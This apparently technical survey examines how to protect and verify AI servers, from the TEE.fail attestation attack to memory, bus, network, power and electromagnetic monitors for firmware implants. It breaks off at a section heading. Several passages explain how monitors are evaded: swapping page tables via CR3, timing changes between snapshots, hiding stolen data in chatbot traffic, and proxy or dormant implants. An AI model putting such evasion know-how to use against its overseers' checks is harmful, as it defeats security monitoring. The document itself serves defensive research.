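Attestation depends on keeping a private key secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments of recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attack requires physical access to the server and, by their estimate, less than $1,000 of equipment. In some cases they recovered attestation keys from fully updated machines. Anyone with such a key can produce a valid attestation report for a machine that has no protection.

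The researchers showed that this also affects NVIDIA's protected computing mode, because a customer could receive convincing reports that a GPU job was protected when it was not. Including a fresh random number in each report does not prevent this if the attacker can sign the report.

Vendors never claimed that these products resist physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude such attacks, and list this among the gaps in current accelerators. For a developer that runs its own guarded building, the risk from TEE.fail comes mostly from insiders and from tampering while servers are in transit. TEE.fail is more serious for anyone renting a server from a company they have reason to distrust, because remote attestation is supposed to let them use the server without trusting that company.

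### Build it into the accelerator, or put it outside?

There are two main views on how to improve this. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard relies on features built into the accelerator for machine security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, argues for adding separate devices outside the chip.

Model weights have to be unencrypted during computation. The argument for building security into the accelerator is that if the weights are decrypted only there, every other part handles encrypted data. An implant in the BMC, a drive or a network card could still disrupt the work, but it would have very little to steal. The security of the weights would then depend on one type of chip instead of dozens of components from many companies.

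That chip has to meet demanding conditions. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators that:

- accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even when an attacker controls the host
- sign reports of the firmware they started, and authenticate one another without relying on the host
- deny the host access to memory that holds sensitive data, under settings that the host cannot change
- encrypt all traffic to other accelerators
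- detect or resist physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted

They also want every program that runs on the accelerator, not just the firmware, to carry a valid signature. They don't consider this sufficient, because a compromised host might still combine permitted operations in a sequence that leaks data. One suggestion is for the firmware to enforce an approved order of operations. Another is to merge operations into larger, pre-checked programs, which would need no help from the chip maker but would be more work for the developer.

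No current commercial accelerator appears to meet every requirement on the list. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, so the owner still has to trust the host's hardware. TEE.fail makes that dependence look riskier than it did when NVIDIA designed the chips.

Hardware security features take years to develop, and customers need to request them before a design is finished. The standard's goal is for AI developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, but Thiergart and colleagues list the timely availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. The standard is still an early draft. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version as 0.1, last updated on 4 June 2026.

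#### The case for separate devices

Baker and colleagues count built-in features as the first of six largely independent layers of verification. They think these features could offer the best view of what a chip is doing, but they expect current versions to be hackable. In an Intel report they cite, the company counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected computing and root-of-trust technologies. Experts also told the researchers that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

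One of their complaints is that leading AI chips lack a region devoted solely to security. That seems at least partly out of date, since Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a dedicated security processor. It is harder to dismiss their point that chip makers have commercial reasons not to delay a chip to improve its security.

Their strongest argument is probably that an external device could be retrofitted to chips that are already installed. Manufacturers can often repair firmware, but usually not a flaw in the silicon. Replacing 4 million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate they cite. Because the device does not have to compete on speed, its designers could also keep it simple, choose trusted suppliers and publish the design.

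The two proposed external layers are network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which record quantities such as power draw. Precise results might require a device for every accelerator, which would mean millions of devices. For example, a $300 monitor would add 1% to the price of a $30,000 GPU, or $1.2 billion for 4 million GPUs, before the cost of installation and analysis. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but would leave more room for error. The most thorough taps would require changes to the hardware around the accelerator, which would lose much of the advantage of retrofitting.

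The draft standard and the working paper disagree partly because they deal with different opponents. The draft standard is for a developer that wants its servers to be secure and can choose what to buy. The working paper is about states checking one another, where the owner of the chips may be cheating and the checker may not trust the manufacturer either. A developer worried about its own suppliers also wants secure servers and can choose what to buy, but like the checker, it may not trust the manufacturer.

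Baker and colleagues' case for independence also applies to firmware monitoring, but they propose these devices for checking which AI jobs a data centre ran, so the methods would need separate testing on altered firmware. They also admit that dedicated security devices have a poor record themselves.

The proposals conflict on encryption. The draft standard requires accelerators to encrypt everything they send each other, but this kind of network tap is useful only if the data is unencrypted or the checker has the key. Sharing the key would give attackers another place to steal it from. Power sensors avoid this conflict because a chip draws current whether or not its communications are encrypted, but they reveal far less about what the chip is doing.

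## How can a separate processor watch a server's memory, buses and network traffic?

Attestation mostly describes what a device loaded when it started. To learn what happens after that, a separate processor can read the server's memory directly, monitor its internal buses, or count the traffic through its network card. Researchers have built prototypes of all three and caught real malware with some of them. Nearly all of these experiments used malware that attacks the operating system. The main exception, a 2017 study of UEFI firmware, ran in simulation.

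### Copilot's periodic snapshots

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes a small computer on a card that plugs into a server and checks the server's memory. It was built to detect rootkits, malicious programs that hide an intruder's files, programs and network connections. The most capable rootkits do this by altering the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The card reads main memory through direct memory access (DMA), the mechanism that network cards and drives use to move data without the main processor's help. The kernel plays no part in the transfer, so an altered kernel can't supply a false copy the way a BMC implant can. The monitoring works as follows:

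1. While the administrator still believes the server is clean, the card calculates fingerprints of the kernel's code, of any add-on modules, and of the table that the kernel uses to find the right function for each request from a program.
2. Every 30 seconds, the card reads the same areas again and recalculates the fingerprints.
3. If one has changed, the card reports it to a separate laptop over its own cable.
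4. A person decides whether the change was legitimate, such as a new driver.

The laptop also polls the card at intervals. An attacker might be able to disable the card by resetting the server's expansion bus, but the missing reports would be a warning.

Copilot detected 12 publicly available rootkits, each within 30 seconds of installation, and slowed the server by less than 1% on average. These rootkits were fairly easy to detect because ten of them altered the one table that Copilot checked. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that a clever rootkit could use one of the kernel's many other tables. The average slowdown also stays low only if checks are infrequent, because the server's memory throughput fell by 7 to 10% while a check was running.

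### Why snapshots miss short-lived changes

Suppose a monitor takes a snapshot every T seconds and an attacker's change lasts d seconds, where d is less than T. If the attacker starts at a random moment, the chance that a snapshot catches the change is d/T.

Copilot takes a snapshot every 30 seconds, so a change that lasts 3 seconds has a 10% chance of being in one. If the attacker repeats the change five times at random moments, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A change that lasts a thousandth of a second has a 1 in 30,000 chance of being in a snapshot. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can avoid it, and might be able to work out the schedule from a brief drop in memory speed every 30 seconds.

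A monitor that takes snapshots of memory can miss some rootkits because they hide themselves almost immediately. *KI-Mon* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a rootkit that loads as a kernel module. Linux keeps a list of loaded modules, and the rootkit deletes its own entry as soon as it has loaded. The list then looks normal, but the malicious code is still in memory. A monitor that checks this list would have to take a snapshot after the rootkit loads and before it deletes its entry.

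Taking snapshots more often reduces memory bandwidth. On Lee and colleagues' test system, bandwidth fell by more than 20% once the interval between snapshots dropped below a millisecond.

### From snapshots to events

Vigilare, a 2012 design, continuously monitors the memory bus. Every write to memory crosses the bus, so Vigilare can raise an alarm as soon as something writes to an area that should never change, such as the kernel's code. It can detect the write no matter how quickly the attacker undoes the change.

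Vigilare reports only that a write took place, not the value written. That is enough for monitoring the kernel's code, but the kernel routinely and legitimately rewrites many of its data structures. KI-Mon, which followed a year later, captures both the address and the value of each write. Its hardware first discards writes to unmonitored areas, then compares the remaining values with a short list of permitted ones and passes only the mismatches to the monitor's own processor.

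This works well for pointers, which are stored addresses that tell the processor where to find a function. A pointer to a file-reading function has only a few legitimate destinations, so any other value is probably an attack. The list of modules is harder, because adding or removing an entry is perfectly normal. KI-Mon therefore responds to each new entry with a series of checks:

1. It takes a fingerprint of the new module's code.
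2. It waits 30 milliseconds and checks whether the module is still on the list.
3. If the module has gone, it checks whether the kernel has also released the module's memory.
4. If the memory still appears to be in use, it takes a second fingerprint. If the two match, the module is still loaded and something has hidden it.

A rootkit could wait longer than 30 milliseconds before hiding, so Lee and colleagues suggest several checks at random times. The prototype detected both attacks they tried, which they adapted from real rootkits. The test was small, but it included the module-hiding attack that snapshots tend to miss.

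The hardware is a bigger obstacle to using this in an AI server. The prototype watched a 50 MHz processor with 64 megabytes of memory, on a programmable chip where all the parts shared one bus, so a monitor attached to that bus received everything sent over it. In a current server, each memory channel runs straight from the main processor to its memory modules, which leaves no obvious place to attach a monitor. One later design, MGuard, put the monitor inside a memory module. Even there, it would presumably receive only scrambled data if the processor encrypts its main memory, as many recent server processors can.

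### The semantic gap

A monitor that reads memory from outside gets only raw data. The semantic gap is the difference between this data and what it represents inside the monitored system. To check the kernel's code, for instance, a monitor first needs the code's location in memory.

Copilot's solution shows how much a monitor can end up taking on trust. Programs and the kernel use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations in the memory chips. DMA requires physical addresses. On the 32-bit Linux systems that Petroni and colleagues used, the translation for the main part of the kernel is a simple subtraction:

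physical address = virtual address − 0xC0000000

The virtual address 0xC0100000 therefore corresponds to the physical address 0x00100000. Other parts of the kernel, including the add-on modules, do not follow this rule. To find them, Copilot reads the kernel's page tables, the lists that the processor uses to translate addresses. These tables are in the monitored server's memory, and an attacker who controls the kernel can change them.

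A monitor outside the processor can't read CR3, the processor register that holds the physical address of the page tables currently in use. *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (Chevalier, Villatel and colleagues, 2017) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can make a second set of page tables that lead to altered kernel code, then change CR3 to point to them. The monitor keeps checking the original tables and code, which are intact, while the processor runs the altered code. Other researchers demonstrated an evasion of this kind in 2014. According to Chevalier and colleagues, Vigilare, KI-Mon and MGuard all have this limitation.

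### Firmware that reports on itself

On Intel and AMD processors, the part of the UEFI firmware that stays active after start-up runs in system management mode (SMM), which has more privileges than the operating system. A special interrupt stops the operating system and switches every processor core into this mode. The firmware then runs from protected memory that the operating system cannot read, and handles things such as power events and changes to Secure Boot settings.

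Normally, only this code can rewrite the UEFI flash chip while the operating system is running. An attacker who controls this code could install an implant that survives a restart. Copilot can't monitor the code because plug-in cards can't access the protected area either.

Chevalier and colleagues, mostly at HP Labs, avoided the semantic gap by having the firmware report its own behaviour. They changed the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, so that the finished firmware sends messages to a co-processor as it runs. This second processor has its own memory, which the main processor cannot access.

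The messages mainly describe control flow, the order in which a program's functions run. When a function finishes, the processor jumps back to a return address that it saved in memory beforehand. If an attacker manages to overwrite that address, the processor jumps wherever the attacker chooses. Overwriting a pointer to a function has the same effect. The firmware therefore sends three kinds of message:

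- The return address, at the start and again at the end of each function. The co-processor keeps its own copy of the first and raises an alarm if the second is different.
- The destination of each call through a pointer, together with a number that identifies the place in the code that made the call. The co-processor checks that the destination is a function that accepts and returns the right types of data.
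- The saved value of CR3 and the location of the protected memory area, at the end of each interrupt. Neither should change after start-up.

An attacker who has just taken over the firmware would want to delete these messages or send false ones. The design therefore puts a one-way queue between the two processors. The main processor can only add messages, and the co-processor can only remove them. The queue also rejects anything sent while the main processor is outside SMM, so malware in the operating system cannot add fake messages. The firmware reports each jump before making it, so the message that reveals the attack is already in the queue when the attacker gains control.

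#### What the simulation found

Chevalier and colleagues tested this approach with two real open-source firmware packages, EDK II and coreboot, on simulated hardware. They used QEMU to test detection and gem5 to estimate speed. The simulated co-processor was a 500 MHz ARM Cortex-A5, and the main processor ran at 2 GHz.

Commercial SMM code is mostly secret, so the researchers wrote their own firmware functions with flaws modelled on published ones. They tried four attacks. One overwrote a return address, one overwrote a function pointer, one changed the location of the protected memory, and one supplied a pointer from attacker-controlled data. The monitor detected all four and raised no false alarms.

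Speed matters because the operating system stops while this firmware runs. Intel's test suite sets 150 microseconds as the acceptable limit for one interruption. The most demanding function in the test, which saves a firmware setting, took about 52 microseconds with monitoring. It sent 392 data packets at a simulated 128 nanoseconds each, or about 50 microseconds, so sending messages presumably took nearly all of the 52 microseconds. Existing security co-processors use a slower method that takes about 3.75 microseconds per message. At that speed, the function's 195 messages would take about 730 microseconds, far over the limit. A practical version therefore needs new hardware for the queue.

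The co-processor took about 230 microseconds to process those messages. An alarm would arrive within a millisecond of the attack, which is too late to prevent it but probably early enough to restore clean firmware before the next restart.

These results are encouraging, but four attacks is a very small sample, and the researchers chose attacks of the kind that the monitor checks for. Commercial firmware might also trigger false alarms if its programmers used functions in irregular ways, which the researchers did not find in the code they tested. An attacker could still redirect a call to a wrong function of the right type. In EDK II this would often be impossible, because 158 of the 228 groups of interchangeable functions had only one member, and the largest had 13. Attacks that change only data, such as tricking genuine code into saving a harmful setting, would probably also go undetected.

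#### The price of trusting the messages

Copilot needs no cooperation from the server's software. Chevalier and colleagues' monitor gets much better information, but only if the firmware is genuine when it starts and nobody can rewrite its code afterwards. They rely on signature checks and a root of trust to establish that the firmware is genuine, and on write-protected memory to keep its code from being changed. An implant present from the start could send the monitor an unbroken series of normal messages. The monitor is only partly independent, so it makes more sense as an addition to start-up checks than as a replacement.

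The monitor also covers only one part of the firmware. The 18-year-old EDK II flaw, for example, is in network start-up code that the researchers did not monitor. Adding the messages requires the firmware's source code, so in practice the server's manufacturer would have to do it. HP already sells Sure Start, which monitors SMM code, but Chevalier and colleagues could not compare it with their design because HP had not published the details.

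| Monitor | What it observes | When it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Copies of parts of main memory | Every 30 seconds | Changes that an attacker reverses between checks |
| Vigilare | Writes to memory that should never change | Continuously | Attacks on data that the kernel legitimately changes |
| KI-Mon | Addresses and values of writes | When an unexpected value appears | Changes to processor registers such as CR3 |
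| Chevalier and colleagues' monitor | Messages from the firmware | Each time the firmware runs | Implants present from the start, and attacks that change only data |

### Parts that watch one another

Most of these designs add a processor to the server, but an AI server already contains dozens of small processors. In the April 2026 white paper *Firmware-Based Monitoring for Bus-Based Computer Systems*, NIST researchers Venkataramani and Rekhi propose using those by reprogramming the firmware of ordinary components so that each one also monitors the others.

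No component is trusted by default. Each one passively observes the traffic on the bus it is connected to and extracts evidence from it. The components then share this evidence alongside their usual communication and decide which of them is compromised using a consensus algorithm, a procedure that lets a group reach a common decision even if some members are faulty or dishonest.

Suppose an implant in a network card reads data from a drive that the card has no reason to access, and the card's firmware reports that the card was idle. If three other components on the same bus recorded the transfer, a majority vote would reject the card's report. The implant would also have to compromise several of those components to stay hidden.

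When components vote by exchanging unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f dishonest ones. The DGX B300's main processors, BMC, accelerators, cluster network cards, DPUs, drives and power supplies total 43 parts. If each had a vote, the group could tolerate 14 dishonest members, since 3 × 14 + 1 = 43. But the 12 power supplies probably run much the same firmware, and so do the ten drives, which means two flaws, one in each type, could give an attacker 22 votes. Signed messages would help only if the implants could not use the signing keys. It would probably be better to count votes by type of component than by individual part.

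The proposal also depends on components being able to see each other's traffic. In current servers, the main expansion connection, PCI Express, gives each card its own link to a switch or processor, so a drive normally can't observe what a network card sends. The management bus that connects the BMC to other parts is often shared, so it might be a better place to start monitoring.

NIST describes the approach as low-cost and calls the paper an "important early step" in encouraging research. For now, the approach is best treated as a design proposal. Its main advantage is that it needs little or no extra hardware, but the monitors therefore run on the same kind of firmware that an attacker might have altered.

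### Counting traffic on the network card

A network card is a good place for a monitor because malware usually has to send data through the card to communicate with the outside. In *Real-Time Multi-Modal Subcomponent-Level Measurements for Trustworthy System Monitoring and Malware Detection* (2025), Khorrami, Karri and Krishnamurthy tested this at New York University on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor and a programmable 40-gigabit network card. They rewrote part of the card's firmware to count the traffic passing through it.

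The card records the number of packets and bytes sent and received for each internet address and port, at intervals as short as 10 milliseconds. It encrypts the counts and adds a timestamp and an authentication code, so that software handling them later can't change them unnoticed or replay old ones. A second computer can request the counts over the network and receive them directly from the card, without involving the host. The researchers found no significant loss of network speed.

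The clearest result involved Reptile, a remote-access program for Linux that includes a rootkit. Reptile hides its files, programs and network connections from the operating system. It waits for a special signal on one network port and then gives the attacker a command line on the machine. Measurements on the host did not show this connection, but the card's counts did. An owner could therefore detect the rootkit by looking for traffic that is in the card's counts but missing from the host's measurements.

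This comparison works because hiding something from the host creates a mismatch between the host's own view and any record the host does not control, so it doesn't require a list of known malware or a detailed model of normal behaviour.

#### Which measurements the host still takes

Khorrami and colleagues also tested a broader set of malware. They ran each sample in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they could restore to a clean state. Many malicious programs stop if they cannot reach the internet, so a second computer imitated ordinary internet services. Each recording lasted 820 seconds and began 400 seconds before the malware started, to capture normal activity. The detectors learned only from recordings without malware and flagged anything unusual.

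| Measurement | Where it came from | Samples detected, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor event counters | Software on the host | 30 |
| Processor power use | Software on the host | 16 |
| Network traffic | Firmware on the network card | 19 |
| Counters and power together | Software on the host | 30 |
| All three | Both | 39 |

The researchers selected samples that visibly affected these measurements, so the total of 39 out of 39 is not a detection rate. The differences between rows are more informative. The network card caught nine samples that the host's measurements missed, but missed 20 that the host's measurements caught.

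Those 20 are a problem for the study's aim of detecting malware without trusting the main processor. Perf, a standard Linux tool running on the host, collected the event counts and power readings, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could falsify both. The GPU measurements also appear to depend on the host, since they track programs' requests to the operating system. If the host's figures are unreliable, only the network card's 19 detections remain. A power sensor outside the computer might recover some of the rest, but power was the weakest of the three measurements and detected nothing that the event counters missed.

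The card cannot count traffic that a BMC sends through a separate network port, so an implant in the BMC could use that port to avoid being counted. An attacker could also replace the card's firmware with a version that omits its own traffic from the totals. A network switch outside the server could provide a second count, unless the attacker had compromised it too.

#### The same idea for storage

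Khorrami and colleagues describe a related prototype called SHIELD, which puts a programmable chip between a computer and its drive. The chip records each read and write and interprets the structure of the file system, so it can distinguish changes to a file's contents from changes to the information about where files are stored. SHIELD is meant to detect ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files.

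A device in this position could in principle also check that a drive returns the same data the server wrote to it, which would catch drive firmware that alters training data. The prototype was not built for this. It reached about 270 megabytes per second on an old type of drive connection, and the drives in a modern AI server are many times faster.

### Reading host memory from a DPU

Like Copilot's card, the two DPUs in a DGX B300 run separately from the host and can read main memory by DMA. NVIDIA's security product DOCA Argus uses BlueField DPUs in this way to examine the host's memory for signs of an intrusion. NVIDIA says that Argus needs no software on the host and does not slow it down.

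These are the vendor's claims about its design, and they give little indication of how often Argus would detect a real attack. Copilot's results make the first claim plausible, since a card with no software on the host did detect rootkits. The second is harder to accept literally, because reading memory uses some memory bandwidth. The effect may well be too small to notice on a modern server if the DPU reads only small areas.

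A DPU may miss some firmware compromises because it can't read everything on the server. Copilot could not read the protected memory that SMM uses, and a DPU presumably can't either. A DPU also can't read the processor's registers, so the CR3 evasion could work against it unless NVIDIA has found another way to verify the page tables. The BMC keeps its firmware in its own memory, outside the host memory that Argus examines. A DPU could therefore detect a BMC implant that alters the operating system, but might miss one that sits idle.

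Modern servers also have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which Copilot did not have to deal with. It controls which parts of main memory each card may access, and the host normally configures it. This helps defend against malicious cards, but a compromised host might use it to block a DPU or redirect its reads to a clean copy. Blocking would be easy to detect, while a convincing copy would be harder, although the attacker would have to keep it consistent with everything else the DPU could see.

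In *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues run their monitor on a co-processor that Intel already includes in its platforms. This saves the cost of a separate card, but the owner has to trust Intel's firmware as well as the monitor.

### Taps on network links

A network tap needs no cooperation from the computers at either end of the link. In an AI data centre, a tap can go on the frontend network, which connects the servers to users and the outside world, or on the backend network, which connects accelerators to each other while they work on the same job.

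*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the frontend network. The device has to capture all traffic entering or leaving the data centre and store cryptographic fingerprints of it. A verifier can later challenge the operator about any selection of these fingerprints. The design is meant for an outside party checking on the data centre's owner, but an owner worried about implants could use a similar record to look for signs that model weights had been stolen.

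According to the paper, a frontend tap makes it harder to get the results of secret computing jobs out of the building, but does not directly prevent the jobs. The same would apply to an implant, which could still corrupt a model or damage a server without sending anything outside.

A thief could also hide stolen data inside legitimate traffic. The design makes the strong assumption that the operator can't hide much information this way. Chatbot services typically send their answers a few words at a time, which is an inefficient use of data, according to the paper. The extra bytes around each piece of text could presumably carry stolen data. A tap on the frontend also has to cover the management network, because an implant in a BMC could otherwise send its data through that.

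The paper suggests taps on the backend as a further layer, because they could capture the numbers that accelerators exchange during a computation. NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, carries up to 900 gigabytes per second for each H100 GPU, or 3.24 petabytes an hour at full speed, so a tap would have to store fingerprints or samples instead of the data itself.

Even if a monitor captured all the data, someone would still have to interpret it. This is the semantic gap again, on a larger scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open problem how to show, from the data passing between accelerators, that a cluster ran only the job its operator declared. Suitable taps for collecting that data may not exist yet.

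#### What encryption hides

Encryption would hide most of the data that a backend tap can read. NVIDIA's H100 can already encrypt its PCI Express traffic when a single GPU runs in protected mode, which adds some delay. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argued that protected computing across several GPUs would probably require encrypted NVLink connections too, to prevent interception. NVIDIA's plan to protect those links in Vera Rubin suggests this was right.

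Overhead is unlikely to stop this trend. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an accelerator's computing power, energy or board space. Dedicated encryption circuits are already common in fast network cards.

A tap on an encrypted link can record when data moved, how much moved and which devices exchanged it, even without the key. Training tends to repeat the same communication pattern thousands of times, so a GPU that contacted an unfamiliar device or sent twice as much data as usual might stand out. The tap would not detect an implant that changed a few numbers in an ordinary message, because the encrypted message would have the same length and arrive at about the same time. An implant in the GPU's own firmware might be able to alter the numbers before the GPU encrypts them, and the receiving GPU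 would then accept the message as authentic.

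## Can power draw or electromagnetic emissions reveal altered firmware?

External sensors that measure power draw or electromagnetic emissions have often detected many kinds of altered code on microcontrollers and single-board computers, mostly when that code ran during the measurement. Nobody appears to have published a test on a BMC, a server's UEFI start-up or a whole server.

These measurements are appealing because an implant has little control over them. It can display a false version number, as iLOBleed did, but executing instructions always draws current.

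### Why different code leaves a different trace

The transistors in a digital chip work as switches. When a logic gate changes its output, it charges or discharges the tiny capacitance of the wires and transistors connected to it. The charge comes from the power supply, so a burst of switching briefly raises the current. Multiplying two numbers and reading memory switch different gates and may take different numbers of steps, so the current depends on which instructions run and in what order. Chips also emit electromagnetic radiation because the changing current produces a changing magnetic field.

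Most of this radiation comes from the system clock, the regular pulse that paces the chip's work, according to *A Survey of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2019). Running software varies the clock signal. If a program repeats a loop every T seconds, extra peaks appear in the spectrum 1/T above and below the clock frequency.

*EMMA* (Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues, 2019) used this effect on an Arduino Uno, a hobbyist board with a 16 MHz clock. Each pass through one of the paper's loops takes 20 clock cycles, so the nearest peaks should be 16 MHz / 20 = 800 kHz from the clock frequency. Adding a single-cycle instruction lengthens each pass to 21 cycles and moves the peaks to about 762 kHz from the clock frequency. A receiver can easily detect a shift of that size, but only because the loop repeats the extra instruction thousands of times.

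Three kinds of instrument are common in this research:

- A current probe measures the total current in one wire, either from the magnetic field around it or from the voltage across a small resistor. It picks up everything that the wire supplies.
- A near-field antenna is a small coil held close to a chip. It mostly picks up the circuits nearest to it and needs no electrical contact, but moving it changes the signal.
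- An impedance measurement sends a weak signal into the chip's power pin and records how much of it comes back. Awal, Thompson and Rahman (2023), in *Utilization of Impedance Disparity Incurred from Switching Activities*, explain that each gate connects its output through one of two kinds of transistor, with different resistance and capacitance. The reflected signal therefore changes with the code.

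### Measuring distance from the reference

Detection usually involves five steps:

1. Record many runs of a device that is known to be clean, to serve as the reference.
2. Align the recordings in time, because two identical runs look different if one starts slightly later.
3. Reduce each recording to a few features, such as average current or duration.
4. Calculate how far a new run is from the reference.
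5. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Clean runs that were not used for the reference show how many false alarms a given threshold causes.

The third step can be drastic. Awal and colleagues started with 10,000 frequencies, kept the 338 most informative, and combined those into 34 features. For the fourth step, a common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m)

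Here x contains the features of the new run, and m contains their averages over the clean runs. The covariance matrix S describes how much each feature varies between clean runs and how the features vary together.

Suppose a controller's start-up draws 500 mA on average, with a standard deviation of 10 mA, and takes 800 ms, with a standard deviation of 5 ms. Clean runs that take longer tend to draw less current, with a correlation of −0.8. The variances are therefore 100 and 25, the covariance is −0.8 × 10 × 5 = −40, and the formula becomes:

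D² = (25a² + 80ab + 100b²) / 900

where a is the difference in current and b the difference in time.

| New run | a | b | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 mA, 805 ms | −10 | +5 | (2,500 − 4,000 + 2,500) / 900 = 1.1 |
| 510 mA, 805 ms | +10 | +5 | (2,500 + 4,000 + 2,500) / 900 = 10 |

If the features follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean runs have a D² above 9.21. With that threshold, the run at 510 mA sets off an alarm and the run at 490 mA does not, although both are one standard deviation from the average in each feature. Longer clean runs normally draw less current, so a run that takes longer and draws more is suspicious and could be caused by additional code.

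Researchers also use simpler distance measures, or machine-learning models that produce a score. For example, *AuthEM* (Yilmaz, Khan and colleagues) compares the emissions of car controllers with a reference by measuring the difference between two probability distributions. All these methods need a clean reference. If an implant was already present when the owner recorded the reference, the implant counts as normal.

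### Results on small devices

*WattsUpDoc* (Clark, Ransford and colleagues, 2013) measured power at the wall outlet. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) measured power on the circuit board to screen microcontrollers before a manufacturer builds them into a product. The table compares their results with those of the electromagnetic and impedance studies.

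| Device and year | What differed from normal | Recordings | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine for mixing drugs, 2013 | Malware not used in training | From a set of 2,343 five-second segments | 92.1% | About 26% |
| Electrical substation computer, 2013 | Malware not used in training | From a set of 2,634 five-second segments | 80.8% | About 4% |
| Arduino Uno, 2019 | Four attacks on a memory check | 10 runs per attack | 100% | None |
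| Arduino Due, 2023 | Four different activities | 1,780 | 93.6% identified correctly | Not measured |
| XMEGA microcontroller, 2026 | Four malicious changes in one firmware version | 2,000 clean, 2,000 altered | 93.2% | 1% |

The 2013 study is mainly of historical interest. Both machines ran Windows XP Embedded, and the malware attacked the operating system, not the firmware. Clark and colleagues did not report false-alarm rates, so the figures in the table are rough estimates derived from their accuracy, precision and recall. At the estimated rate, the drug-mixing machine would produce a false alarm about every 20 seconds. They doubted that the method would work on ordinary PCs, which do too many different things, but expected it to suit simple devices that run only firmware.

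The impedance study's 93.6% result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the four activities were so different. The Arduino Due was idle, switched lights on and off at the maximum permitted current, encrypted text, or blinked a light while doing calculations in the background. The last activity imitates an infected device that still appears to work normally, but none of the tests compared a genuine program with a slightly altered copy.

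Thummala and colleagues did make that comparison. The microcontroller encrypted short messages while they recorded its power use, and a model trained only on clean recordings gave each new recording a score. They also tested each malicious change separately, with 1,000 recordings apiece and the threshold set for 1% false alarms:

- A delay loop added after the encryption: 99.8% detected.
- A Trojan that runs extra calculations when the message begins with a particular byte: 100% detected.
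- One flipped bit in the encrypted output: 52.6% detected.
- A hidden command that returns a secret: none detected.

The hidden command never ran during the test, so the sensor had nothing to detect. This is a serious limitation for detecting implants, because many of them wait for a signal before running. The flipped bit is also worrying because it did execute and corrupted the output, but barely changed the amount of work.

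Two of these results also look odd. With random messages, the Trojan's trigger would occur only once in 256 runs, so a score of 100% suggests either that the test always used the trigger or that the model responded to some other difference. The model also flagged none of the hidden-command recordings, although it should have flagged about 1% of them even if it could not distinguish them from clean firmware. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the headline figure is based on 2,000 recordings of a single altered device. It is still unknown whether a reference made on one chip works on another.

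For firmware that runs at start-up, the closest evidence is *Embedded System Anomaly Detection via Boot Power Trace Analysis*, a University of Waterloo thesis. It compares short sections of a device's start-up with the corresponding sections of the reference, which allows for small variations in timing. In tests of hardware and firmware attacks on single-board computers and flight controllers, the method achieved F1 scores of 98%, 96% and 85% on three systems. (The F1 score combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that were correct.)

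#### Detecting the update itself

Writing new firmware to a device also produces a recognisable signal. In *FirmEM*, Ugurlu, Yilmaz and Keromytis (2025) held a near-field probe over the main chip of a microcontroller board and recorded its emissions with a $30 radio receiver. Each update lasted a few seconds and produced a distinctive pattern. The pattern was clear around 48 MHz, but the chip's clock signal masked it around 50 MHz.

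The tests used four boards with the same microcontroller, bought from different suppliers. Some lacked a memory chip and a clock component that others had. A reference made from three boards matched the fourth less well than a reference made from the fourth board itself, but a single threshold could still separate updates from other activity. It was much harder to tell which of two very similar firmware versions was running. A laboratory spectrum analyser showed clear differences between them, but these were hard to detect with one of the cheaper radios.

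An owner could use such a sensor to detect unauthorised firmware updates. A sensor near the flash chip might also have exposed iLOBleed's fake updates by showing that no update had taken place. This is speculative, since Ugurlu and colleagues did not test a server.

### Giving the device a task

The hidden command escaped detection because it was idle. A challenge-based check does not have to wait for an implant to act. It requires the device to calculate a checksum, a short value derived from the contents of its memory, while a separate monitor measures how the device performs the calculation. To pass, an implant has to supply the correct checksum and hide itself, both of which take extra work.

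#### Time as the evidence

*VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) relies on timing alone. A server's main processor sends a network card a random number, and the card must return a checksum that depends on that number before a deadline. Once the card's checking code has passed this test, that code fingerprints the rest of the card's memory.

The main danger is a proxy attack, in which the card forwards the task to a faster computer. Even if that computer needs no time at all to find the answer, the messages take time:

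extra delay = time to send the task + time to receive the answer − time the card would have needed

Suppose the messages take 1 ms in total. If an honest card needs 0.3 ms for the task, the proxy attack adds 0.7 ms, which the processor can detect. If an honest card needs 2 ms, the proxy can answer sooner than the card, and the deadline does not expose the attack. Li and colleagues therefore set many short tasks instead of one long one. They also check the fastest devices first, so that a faster device such as a GPU cannot secretly answer for a slower one.

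The host measures the time in this design, so its operating system has to be trustworthy. An independent monitor would itself need to set the tasks and measure the time.

#### Current as the evidence

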